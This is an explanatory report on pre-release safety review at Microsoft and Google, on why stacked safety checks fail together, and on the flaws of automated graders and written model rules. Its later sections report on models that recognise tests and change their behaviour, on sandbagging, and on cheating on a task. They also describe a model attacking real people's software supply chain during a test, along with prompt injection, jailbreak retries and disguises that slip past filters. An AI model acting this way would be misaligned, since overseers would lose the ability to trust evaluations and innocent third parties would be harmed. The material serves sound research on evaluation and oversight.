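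Microsoft finished training MAI-Image-2.6 on July 22, 2026 and released it on August 14, according to its *MAI Image 2.6 Model Card* (2026). That left only 23 days to check the finished model. The model can edit pictures that users supply, presumably including photographs of people they know, and a test suite of only written requests would not cover this use.

### Checks for an agent and a health service

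An email from an AI agent is harder to review than a picture. A reviewer can usually tell whether a picture breaks a rule by looking at it, but a polite email may still go to the wrong person. Microsoft gave Copilot Cowork, its email and calendar agent, a Sensitive Uses review because the agent can act for its user. Reviewers identified risks including prompt injection, harmful content and inaccuracy.

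Cowork can't open anything the user couldn't. It must get the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user already gave permission in the original instructions. Under that exception, someone who writes "send the slides to everyone who asked for them" may have approved 40 emails without seeing any of them. Microsoft reports that in testing, Cowork showed "a higher degree of resistance" to the risks, but does not say what it was compared with.

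Copilot Health answers medical questions, and even a correct answer can be unsafe if the system doesn't know enough about the person asking. In Microsoft's example, someone asks about calf pain without mentioning a recent long-haul flight, which would raise the possibility of a blood clot. Microsoft designed the service to ask follow-up questions and favour credible medical sources. Members of the public and more than 250 licensed clinicians from over two dozen countries assessed it. In May 2026 Microsoft opened it to selected adults in the United States, a group that matched the people in its pre-release research.

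### Expert review, decision and phased release

Once a team has its results, it takes them to reviewers. In 2024 Microsoft introduced an internal tool that gathers the requirements of its AI Standard in one place and a dashboard that tracks whether teams have met them. Responsible AI "champions" and other trained staff help teams prepare. Experts then review how each team has handled risk and add recommendations and requirements. A Sensitive Uses review also produces requirements, which often go beyond the general ones in the Standard.

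These requirements can change how a product works. Microsoft describes a review of Smart Impression, a feature that drafts the summary section of a radiologist's report. The main danger was that a draft would mention something the radiologist had not found or leave out something they had. To meet the reviewers' requirements, the team kept the feature off until a radiologist asked for it and prevented any draft from entering a patient's record without the radiologist's sign-off. These specific safeguards are better evidence of the review's value than the number of cases it handles.

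Microsoft gives less detail about how reviewers decide that a product is safe enough. The Phi developers worked with responsible AI experts on that question and compared their models with similar ones already on the market. Such a comparison gives reviewers something concrete to discuss, but a new model can look acceptable just by being slightly better than poor competitors.

Some tests and rules can stop a release. One Microsoft team runs Ask Microsoft, an agent on the company's websites that answers customers' questions about products and prices. The team halts deployment if the agent falls short of its quality bars, which makes those tests blocking evaluations. Microsoft has also promised to pause development and deployment of its most capable models if it finds a severe risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce. A team deploying another company's application must record the remaining risk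 and its reasons for going ahead. If the application later causes harm, investigators can see whether the team had foreseen it.

Approval often covers only a limited group at first. In the first trial of Smart Impression, more than 100 radiologists used it on 40,000 reports. By the end of a second, wider trial, radiologists were accepting half of its drafts unchanged and almost three quarters with no more than minor edits. Radiologists also told Microsoft in interviews that the drafts saved them time. The acceptance figures are good evidence that the feature was useful but weaker evidence that it was accurate, because a tired radiologist might accept a draft that leaves something out.

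A phased release is particularly helpful for agents, which encounter new websites and collect new memories after launch. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) describes RAMPART, a tool that turns red-team findings into repeatable tests. If a red-teamer fooled the calendar assistant with a poisoned invitation, the team can repeat the attack on every later version.

### Google's launch forums

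Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves models and other reviewers at Google handle applications, so a new Gemini model could pass and a product built on it could still fail. The product's reviewers have their own evidence from application evaluations. According to Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), these evaluations measure how well a product follows the policies that apply to it, and they usually cover safety, privacy and security. Google says the results help "inform launch decisions". It similarly says that releases are informed by the decisions of Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews test results for models. Under this wording, a forum could approve a product that had failed a test. There can be good reasons for that, such as a faulty test, but an outsider can't tell which of Google's evaluations can block a release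 and which are only advisory.

Google's content red team completed at least 350 exercises in 2025, covering text, audio, images, video and agents. Microsoft has completed about 100 operations, but the two counts can't be compared directly because neither company defines its unit. An exercise might last an afternoon and an operation a month.

Google has built a sandbox for testing agents, a closed environment that imitates websites and known attacks. On the live internet, a tester who tricked a shopping agent might order real goods. Google is also introducing "Buddy Agents", which record what the agent under test does and check in real time whether it follows the rules. A separate team tests new kinds of product, including Personal Intelligence, in which the right answer depends on whose data the system is using.

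Google also releases products in stages, first to its own staff, then to trusted testers outside the company, and then to a small share of users. It requires additional testing before it opens a product to people under 18. After launch, it may check whether a risk known from one application has turned up in others. Similarly, when Microsoft confirms a fault in an AI service, it opens cases for other services that use similar models.

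### What the companies leave out

Neither company publishes its pass marks. Microsoft calls the risk from MAI-Image-2 low, and the Ask Microsoft team has quality bars, but outsiders don't know what either threshold is. Even the Phi-4 figures are hard to interpret without a pass mark. A failure rate of 0.4% might be excellent for guesses about someone's personality but intolerable for instructions on self-harm. The companies have a reason to keep the exact settings of their filters private, since attackers could use them. That reason is much weaker for pass marks, because knowing that a product had to answer 99.5% of test questions safely wouldn't tell people which questions it got wrong.

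It's also unclear how often reviewers say no. Microsoft counts the cases it reviewed, but not how many it refused, delayed or sent back for changes, and its case studies cover only products it went on to release. Microsoft is right that a rising number of cases is not in itself a sign of success. A count of refusals alone could also mislead, because reviewers who never refuse anything may be timid, or may give such good early advice that teams fix or drop their worst ideas in time. Figures for delays and required changes would help distinguish the two.

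In these accounts, the companies also say little about how often their checks are wrong. Microsoft compares its automated graders with human reviewers but does not say how often they agree. Neither Microsoft nor Google says how often a product passes review and then turns out to have a serious fault. Microsoft could estimate this by tracing the thousands of reports it receives after release back to the reviews of those products.

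Neither company explains who can overrule a reviewer. Google names its review forums but does not say what happens when a product's managers reject their decisions. At Microsoft, the senior council and divisional managers oversee the Standard. Its old security process let a team appeal a refusal to senior executives, but Microsoft does not say whether its AI reviews work the same way. A Microsoft reviewer who is overruled can use the company's whistleblower process, which was recently updated to cover concerns about AI. OpenAI has described one disputed launch decision, in 2025, but only after it had withdrawn the release.

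## What theory says about stacked checks

Microsoft and Google don't publish how often each of their checks misses a fault. Nobody can calculate how many faults reach users without knowing those rates and whether the checks miss the same faults. Engineers have worked on this problem for decades, mostly for aircraft, nuclear reactors and hospitals, and much of what they learned applies to filters and graders.

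### Holes that line up

The psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens when holes in all the slices line up and a hazard passes through. In a chatbot, the slices might be the model's safety training, a filter on requests and a filter on answers. Reason also described the holes as opening, closing and moving. For example, a filter that caught a forbidden request in March may miss it in April because an engineer has changed the model behind it.

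The argument for using several checks is that their miss rates multiply. Suppose a chatbot produces 10,000 replies that break a rule, and each of three checks misses 10% of the bad replies it sees. The first check lets 1,000 through, the second lets through 100 of those, and the third lets through ten. Together the checks miss 0.1%, and a team may find it much easier to build three mediocre checks than one that misses so few. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) do the same calculation for ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases.

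Independence here means that a fault is no more likely to get past the second check because it got past the first. Suppose instead that each check misses 10% of faults and a fifth of those misses share one cause, such as a slang term that none of the checks recognises. That cause alone lets 2% of all faults (0.2 × 0.1) past every check. Each check misses another 8% for its own reasons, and about 0.05% of faults (0.08³) get past all three that way. In total, about 205 of the 10,000 bad replies get through, roughly twenty times the ten expected from independent checks.

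The team could try to improve this stack in several ways:

| Change to the three checks | Faults that get past all of them |
|---|---|
| None | 2.05% |
| Add a fourth check with the same weakness | 2.00% |
| Halve the misses peculiar to each check | 2.01% |
| Halve the misses that share a cause | 1.05% |

The fourth check is nearly worthless because it doesn't recognise the slang either. In the extreme case, where all ten of Dung and Mai's safeguards fail in exactly the same conditions, the whole set still fails a tenth of the time, and the company has paid for nine safeguards that add no protection.

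Several checks can fail for the same non-technical reason, such as haste. AHRQ's *Swiss cheese model*, a glossary entry from a US health agency, describes a hurried technologist who mislabels an X-ray, a hurried surgeon who doesn't notice, and a rushed attempt to mark the place for the operation. A fixed launch date could weaken an AI company's checks in the same way by leaving less time for testing, tuning the filters and the final review.

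### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Software engineers once hoped that if separate teams wrote the same program, the versions would fail independently. The computer would run all the versions and accept the majority's answer. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that examined radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from one specification and agreed not to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

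Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Independent failures would have produced only about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Many of the mistakes were natural ones. For example, more than one student tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking for only one of the two angles at which they do. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which they had corrected after an earlier experiment. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that ordinary testing may catch the unusual mistakes and miss the common ones. If the second explanation is right, then as an AI company fixes the faults peculiar to each filter, the faults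 that remain will be increasingly alike across filters.

The experiment used students and one small problem, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other programs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated it with AI agents instead of students. They collected 48 working programs in three programming languages, written with models from several companies. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected. Many programs made the same geometrical error, drawing the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

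Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues took the majority answer from every possible trio of programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst trio 419 times. Voting could correct a mistake only if just one of the three programs had made it. A stack of filters is stricter than a vote, since any one filter can block a reply, but a bad reply still gets through if every filter misses it.

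### Why separate work isn't enough

In 1985 Eckhardt and Lee gave a mathematical explanation of why programs fail together even if their authors never communicate. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, set it out for non-specialists. Applied to safety checks, the model starts from the difficulty of a fault, θ, which is the probability that a randomly chosen check will miss it. Two separately built checks both miss a random fault with this probability:

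(average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the usual multiplication. The second measures how much difficulty varies from one fault to another, and it is zero only if every fault is equally hard to catch. Suppose a check misses 5% of ordinary violations and 55% of subtle ones, and a tenth of violations are subtle. It then misses 10% overall. Multiplying their miss rates gives 1% for two such checks, but the variance adds 2.25 percentage points, for a total of 3.25%. Three of them would miss about 1.7% instead of 0.1%. This happens even if the checks are developed without copying, because subtle violations are hard for every check and a fault that gets past one check is probably subtle.

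The remedy is to deliberately build the checks differently. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to versions that teams develop by different methods, so that a case that is hard for one may be easy for another. The covariance between the two sets of difficulties replaces the variance in the formula. This covariance can be negative, so two checks could in theory do better together than independent ones.

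In an image generator, for example, a filter that reads requests would have trouble with "people jumping on a trampoline", which unexpectedly produced children in Microsoft's MAI-Image tests, but a detector that checks the finished picture can detect the children. A second filter on the text of the request would add much less than the detector. Engineers can rarely measure the difficulty of each case well enough to calculate a real failure rate with these formulas, so the theory is more useful for choosing the next safeguard.

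### What AI safeguards have in common

Several of a product's safeguards may be based on the same policy text, so an omission in the policy can weaken all of them. Suppose the maker of a companion app bans replies that turn users against their friends but forgets to mention family. People label the training data according to the policy, engineers build a filter from it, and the automated grader's instructions include it. The app then tells a user that their mother will never understand them. The model hasn't been trained against this, the filter lets it through, and the grader marks it as acceptable. The app might score 99.9% on its evaluation because the grader doesn't count such replies as failures.

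Using one model as both product and grader creates a similar problem. If a model has learned to treat flattery as kindness, it may write flattering replies in the product and approve them in the test. Using a grader from another company may not solve this, because that model may have learned from much the same data. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions with known answers, and found that the errors of each pair of models had a correlation between 0.74 and 0.82. Possible causes are overlapping training data and similar training on human feedback.

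*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measures how much evidence additional AI judges provide when they evaluate other models' answers. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the judges provide about as much evidence as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. One test used 300 pairs of responses from a safety dataset. Three of the judges were leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60, so together they provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. On a more general set of questions, each of the three was right more than 90% of the time, but they all made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

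A panel that includes weaker models can be more accurate than one made up only of leading models. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small open ones, the eleven were equivalent to about 3.1 independent judges on the safety questions. Their majority was right 71% of the time, against 68% for the three leading models alone. The small models made more mistakes, but on different questions. On the general questions, however, the three leading models beat the mixed group by 93% to 92%. A team would have to test both panels against trusted human labels from its own product before choosing one.

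Some of these apparent shared errors may come from the labels. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found that two different kinds of AI grader went wrong in the same places. Possible reasons include overly literal reading, conventions that the scoring guide never stated, and disagreement among the human raters. If people can't agree whether a reply is manipulative, every grader may look wrong because the official answer is doubtful. In that case, the company should rewrite the rule before it buys another grader.

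Training methods can also share weaknesses. Dung and Mai compared seven methods against seven conditions in which they might fail. Methods that train a model on human ratings, AI ratings or supervision from a weaker model share nearly all these conditions. For example, each could fail with a model that only pretends to accept its developers' goals, or on tasks where judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. These methods are also cheap, so a company that chose its safeguards by cost would tend to pick ones that fail together. Dung and Mai based these conclusions on reasoning about the methods, not on measured failures, and their comparison did not cover evaluations or other checks after training.

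### What a clean test can rule out

If a company can't safely multiply the failure rates of its checks, it can test the whole product and count the failures. Suppose it runs 2,000 trials, chosen at random from the kinds of requests users will make, and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were 0.15%, the chance of that result would be 0.9985²⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is no higher than about 0.15%. At a million uses a day, that could mean up to about 1,500 failures daily.

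If n trials produce no failures, statisticians put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this shortcut to surgeons who reported no complications, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. The real rate may be much lower than the limit, but a company would need three million trials without a failure to bring the limit down to one in a million.

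Tests of that kind are possible for modest targets. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate below one in 10,000 requires about 46,000 trials without a failure, and engineers completed a test of that size for the safety system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor. If a trial fails and the team repairs the fault, the cautious course is to restart the count, because the repair may have introduced a new fault. AI companies often change models and filters until shortly before launch, so few of their earlier trials would count under this rule.

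Testing each layer separately takes fewer trials than testing them together, but the layers' miss rates can be multiplied only if the layers fail independently. For example, 300 clean trials are enough to show that a filter misses at most 1% of violations, and three such filters would together miss at most one in a million if they were independent. Butler and Finelli rejected this shortcut for aircraft-grade software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. At such low failure rates, joint failures would be too rare to observe, so experiments can't confirm independence and a team would have to assume it.

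The limit of 0.15% also assumes that the grader detects every failure in the trials. If it misses half of them, the limit doubles to 0.3%. If it has the same weakness as the product and misses every failure of one kind, no number of trials would reveal that kind. The model may also behave better in the trials than in use if it detects that it is being tested.

The most important assumption, that the trials resemble real use, fails when users are hostile. Perneger's 2005 article *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes holes that open, close and line up by chance, but an attacker looks for them. A strange request that gets past every filter might turn up once in ten million ordinary conversations, so a random sample of 2,000 would almost certainly miss it. Once somebody posts it online, thousands of people can use it the same day.

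Attackers can also repeat themselves. If a forbidden request succeeds 1% of the time, someone who tries it 300 times has about a 95% chance of getting at least one forbidden answer. Attackers may also find a disguise, such as a home-made code, that defeats every filter that reads text, which gives those filters a common cause of failure that the designers hadn't introduced. Red-teamers search for such tricks before launch. If they find none, that is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often the checks will fail, because nobody knows how their search compares with the one attackers will make.

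### Model or product?

Critics disagree about where in a system safety checks do the most good. In Normal Tech's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that most questions about misuse make no sense when asked about a model on its own. Their main example is a phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a harmful link. The email may contain only a polite reminder about a deadline, while the harmful content is on the linked web page, which the model has no access to. To refuse every phishing email, a model would have to refuse to write ordinary emails too.

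This argument favours checking the product, because its makers know more about how people will use it. A company can also monitor an account over hundreds of requests, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider much easier than judging one request at a time. But they want the main defences against misuse to be where the harm would happen. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of dangerous websites, which often belong to another company. A tester reviewing an email assistant before launch can't tell a fraudulent reminder from a real one either.

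Cullen replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that a general rule against either is unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a model should refuse to produce child sexual abuse material in any context, and that their argument is weaker for accidents than for misuse. The second concession matters more now that agents act for their users. An agent that tends to delete files nobody asked it to delete may do so in every product built on the same model, so it makes sense to look for the tendency once, in the model.

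Product rules also leave gaps. They don't bind someone who downloads an open model and removes its filters. For example, anyone can remove the system message that fixed Microsoft's Phi-4 speech model. The rules don't cover products that other firms build. They also come too late for harm that a model does during training, or while staff use it internally before there is a product to review. Korzekwa (2023) argued in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* that many proposed AI rules don't address how to create powerful AI safely, which is a different task from selling it safely.

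Supporters of product checks can reply that these gaps are a reason to add other checks, since testing the bare model still can't show how a companion app treats a lonely teenager after three months. They can also point out that attackers often get around a model's safety training, so moving safeguards into the model doesn't solve the problem of open models. These are good arguments for product checks as one layer, but they don't justify a company having only that layer. The critics are right about training and internal use, because a launch review can't stop something that happens before it.

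Another objection is that a final check may make everyone before it careless. The political scientist Scott Sagan made a similar argument about nuclear plants in a 2004 article, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, saying that extra guards can reduce security if each one relies on the others to stay alert. In software engineering, Knight and Leveson cite proposals to accept less reliable programs because a vote among them would correct the errors, and even a suggestion that companies could buy the programs by mail order from hobbyists.

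A little carelessness can cancel the benefit of adding a check. If three independent checks each miss 10% of faults, 0.1% of faults get past all three, and a fourth check with the same miss rate should cut that to 0.01%. But if the teams running the first three relax and their checks start missing 22% each, the total returns to about 0.1%, and the company now relies on a last check that it thought was a spare.

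Bunn answered in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job* that Sagan's argument shows a need for careful planning but doesn't prove that more guards bring no benefit. The same answer works for a launch review, provided the company keeps measuring each layer separately. Microsoft did this when it tested MAI-Image-1 with all external filters switched off. If it repeated that test on every new version, a model team that had begun to rely on the filters would see its model's score get worse, even if the finished product still passed.

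## What controlled experiments show about written rules and pre-release tests

A company that tests each layer separately gets a score for each one, but a score means little if the rule behind it is ambiguous, the grader misreads the rule, or the model behaves differently once real people use it. Researchers have measured all three problems, mostly with models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Models against their makers' own rules

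A company's model should at least pass a test based on the company's own rules and scored by the company's own grader. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test. The team took 118 statements from three documents: OpenAI's Model Spec, Anthropic's 2023 constitution, and the 2022 rules for Sparrow, a research chatbot from Google's DeepMind. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, invented situations that would test each statement and wrote matching requests. For a statement that the model should be "rationally optimistic", one situation was a student who had failed an exam and wanted encouragement. The team kept 20 requests per statement, or 2,360 in total, and checked a small random sample by hand.

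Sixteen models from six companies answered the test requests. When each company's model graded its own replies, Anthropic scored 82% on its own rules, OpenAI 76% on its Model Spec, and Google 64% on the Sparrow rules. Google's score is the hardest to interpret because DeepMind wrote the Sparrow rules for a different system, so a low score doesn't show that Gemini breaks the rules Google has since written for it. OpenAI's score doesn't mean that a quarter of ChatGPT's ordinary answers break the Model Spec, because the team deliberately picked requests that would draw out both good and bad replies.

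Some of the failures were caused by the rule itself. OpenAI's statement on preventing imminent harm told the model to act when someone was in danger, but also to admit its lack of training and give only generic advice. In one test, the graders failed every model shown for explaining how to perform CPR, which could have saved the person's life. Ahmed and colleagues blame the rule's wording and graders that applied it literally rather than as intended. Training a model on those grades could make it less useful in an emergency.

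Another statement, which called for refusals of about one sentence with a brief apology and no preaching, was much easier to grade. GPT-4.1 did well on it, while Anthropic's models often failed because they explained themselves at length. A rule that is easy to grade can still be a bad rule, though, and plenty of users would prefer the explanation.

### Rules that contradict each other

Companies train models partly by rewarding replies that follow the written rules. If two rules conflict, the model may be rewarded for helping on one occasion and for refusing on another. The training then doesn't determine which it will do, so two models trained on the same document can learn to respond differently. Researchers can therefore look for contradictions in the rules by looking for situations where such models give different responses.

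In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested models' written rules on a large scale. They started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation". They drew 150,000 random pairs of these values and had AI models write requests that could not satisfy one value without sacrificing the other. In some versions, the user already strongly favoured one of the values. For example, one user wanted a paragraph promising a company's board that moving to the cloud would definitely save 50%, with no caveats.

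Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. An AI grader scored each reply from 0 (strongly opposed a value) to 6 (strongly favoured it). The researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores, a measure of their spread. The models disagreed substantially on over 70,000 of the more than 300,000 requests.

Five of the models came from OpenAI, so Zhang and colleagues could compare their replies with the Model Spec. Three AI graders judged each reply, which failed if a majority found it non-compliant or ambiguous. All five models failed on 0.7% of the requests where they disagreed least and on 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. When five quite different replies to a request all fail, there may be no reply that would pass.

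One kind of contradiction arises when a user asks for information that could be dangerous but also has legitimate uses in research. Refusing breaks the Model Spec's rule to assume good intentions, while answering may break other rules against causing harm. The section on prohibited content doesn't resolve the conflict because it doesn't list the particular risk.

All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues count this as a violation because, under the Model Spec, models should present any point of view on request and write a tobacco company's business plan without moralising. The comparison is weaker than they suggest, since a tobacco business plan needn't contain false claims about tobacco. But the case does show that a rule can have problems even when every model behaves the same way, so disagreement between models won't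 reveal all of them.

The rules can also be too loose. When a user in a dangerous situation asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, every model refused to explain how to make a gun from household items. All the replies passed, although only some suggested other ways to stay safe. A product team that counted only violations would have no reason to prefer the more helpful models.

These requests are artificial, since few real users force such stark choices, and OpenAI has revised the Model Spec several times since the experiment. The method would still help a team test a draft policy. Suppose a companion app's draft policy tells the model to support users' family ties and to respect their decisions, and a user says they are cutting off an abusive brother. If one model urges reconciliation and another supports the break, the team has found a gap in the policy before users encounter it.

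### How automated graders go wrong

An automated grader receives the rule, the user's request and the reply, often with examples of good and bad replies, and returns a verdict. In SpecEval, each verdict included a true-or-false answer, a reason and a confidence level. Software counts the verdicts to produce a score.

Different graders can give the same product very different scores. Zhang and colleagues had three models judge 5,000 replies against the Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of them as problematic, OpenAI's o3 flagged 35.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 36.5%. Each pair of graders agreed on 68% to 77% of replies, but graders that each flagged 40% of replies at random would agree on 52%. On a standard scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.42.

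The researchers traced most of the disagreements to different readings of the rules. For example, a user asked a model to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in Gen Z slang and emojis, to share with friends, and the model declined. Gemini approved of the refusal because the Model Spec lets a model push back politely when a request goes against the user's interests. Claude objected because the Model Spec also lets a model transform text that the user supplies. Both readings are reasonable. No grader was consistently the strictest, so a company couldn't fix the problem by making one of them more lenient.

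The way a team combines graders' verdicts matters just as much. On the requests that divided OpenAI's models most, all five models failed 9.7% of the time by majority vote of three graders. When Zhang and colleagues counted a reply as a failure if any one grader objected, the figure rose to 49.4%. A company could truthfully report either number as the result of a three-grader test.

Companies usually choose an AI grader by comparing its verdicts with human ones, but this can mislead them when more than one verdict is reasonable. Suppose a user tells a companion app that nobody else understands them, and it replies, "I'm always here." A human rater might consider "supportive" and "encourages dependence" equally fair, but the form allows only one label. The grader then gets credit for matching whichever one the raters picked. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025)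 found that the grader chosen by common methods performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for several correct ratings. A team could start by letting its raters tick every label they consider reasonable.

Even a fairly accurate grader can make an improvement look smaller than it is. Suppose the companion app breaks a rule in 1% of conversations. Its grader catches 90% of the violations but also flags 2% of the acceptable conversations, so it reports a violation rate of 2.9%. The team then halves the real rate to 0.5%, but the reported rate falls only to 2.4%, because most of the conversations the grader flags are acceptable.

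### When two success rates can't be compared

Red teams often report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that the grader judges successful. Companies use these rates to show that a fix worked or that one model is safer than another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that many such comparisons don't support the conclusions people draw from them.

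The Microsoft team compares the problem to a medical trial. If 65% of patients on a new drug survive for two years and 40% on the old one survive for three, the figures don't show that the new drug is better, because they cover different periods. The team found similar mistakes in well-known studies of jailbreaks. Two jailbreak success rates are comparable only if they use the same kinds of harmful request, the same conditions for the attacker and the same definition of success. The grader must also apply that definition accurately, but accurate grading doesn't help if the definition has nothing to do with harm. A team could define a harmful reply as any reply containing the word "hibiscus" and measure it perfectly without learning anything about safety.

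Differences in the number of attempts often cause confusion. Some testers try each attack once, while others try it many times and count it as a success if any reply breaks the rules. Chouldechova and colleagues tested the effect of repeated attempts on 100 malicious requests while varying the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its replies are. The average success rate for single attempts barely changed except at the highest temperatures, but the chance of success for individual requests changed a great deal.

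Two products with the same average attack success rate can respond very differently to repeated attempts. Suppose a red team tries 100 requests on each product and 20 succeed on both. In the first product, the same 20 requests always work and the rest never do, so repeating them ten times changes nothing. In the second, every request works 20% of the time, so with ten tries each, about 89 of them will succeed at least once. The second product is far more dangerous to expose to a determined attacker, although a single round of testing would rate the two as equal.

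### Models that recognise tests

A clear rule and a good grader don't guarantee that a test predicts what happens in use. For example, OpenAI's evaluations looked good before it released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users in April 2025. One suspected reason for such gaps is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably in a test.

Models were already good at telling tests from real use in 2025. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes an experiment in which nine models read 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. The clues included formatting and synthetic web pages. The models also tended to mistake real use for tests.

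Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in a test in 10% to 15% of behavioural audits, compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, saw so much awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) without substantial further experiments. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which also tests models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers can't yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended, which makes oversight more important. Its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, concludes that many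 of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

Anthropic reports that in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, an AI judge connected the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. This is a narrower measure than how often the model mentions a test. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity, and the judge then scored how far that awareness had shaped what the model did. The equivalent figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

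The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic gives little or no idea of how much, or in which direction, evaluation awareness changed the model's behaviour. The complaint is fair, because users will see worse behaviour than the testers did if awareness made the model more careful, but may see better behaviour if the model took more risks because it thought nothing was real.

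In its 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledged that models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe, so its measurements of this may be too low, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Anthropic also described "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. A model might do this to hide a dangerous ability and improve its chances of release.

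### What the model thinks the test is for

Models can behave worse in safety tests than in real use, the opposite of the obvious worry. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, a study at OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) used a test of whether agents respect warnings they come across during long tasks. They compared six models' results with the models' behaviour in similar real situations, taken from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

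The models mentioned in their reasoning that they suspected a test in 57% to 84% of test cases, depending on the model, compared with 5% to 24% of real ones. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting prompt injection. This makes some sense, since an agent that mistakes a warning for an attacker's trick has a good reason to ignore it.

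Those figures alone might only reflect differences in capability, since the more capable attempts could have been better at both guessing the purpose and heeding the warning. Hsu and Arnesen therefore ran a second experiment that varied what they told the models. Telling a model only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose raised its success rate substantially, and telling it the wrong one lowered it. This is much stronger evidence that a model's belief about the purpose affects its behaviour, though the study covered only six models and its test cases only approximately matched real ones.

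In a small outside experiment, a model cheated less when told it was being tested. The blogger peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the older Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. Peralice describes the results as very tentative, and the chart covers only one task, chosen because it had been revealing before. The added line also hinted at what the test was for, so the result is compatible with OpenAI's.

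A launch reviewer can't correct for these effects by subtracting a fixed amount from every score, because some tests make a model look better than it is and others make it look worse. The scores may still help in comparing versions. OpenAI notes in *How we measure alignment* that models with better results on the warnings test also tended to do better in real use.

Reviewers should be particularly careful with results that show no problems. AISI found that two Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, made no unprompted attempt to sabotage safety research, but it couldn't rule out that the models behaved differently because they knew they were being evaluated.

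### Asking the model

Testers can also ask a model what it thinks is happening and what it would do, but an AISI investigation gives a reason to distrust the answers. During one of the institute's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software supply chain of real people unconnected to the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in a simulation, studied the model's reasoning and questioned it about the limits of its task.

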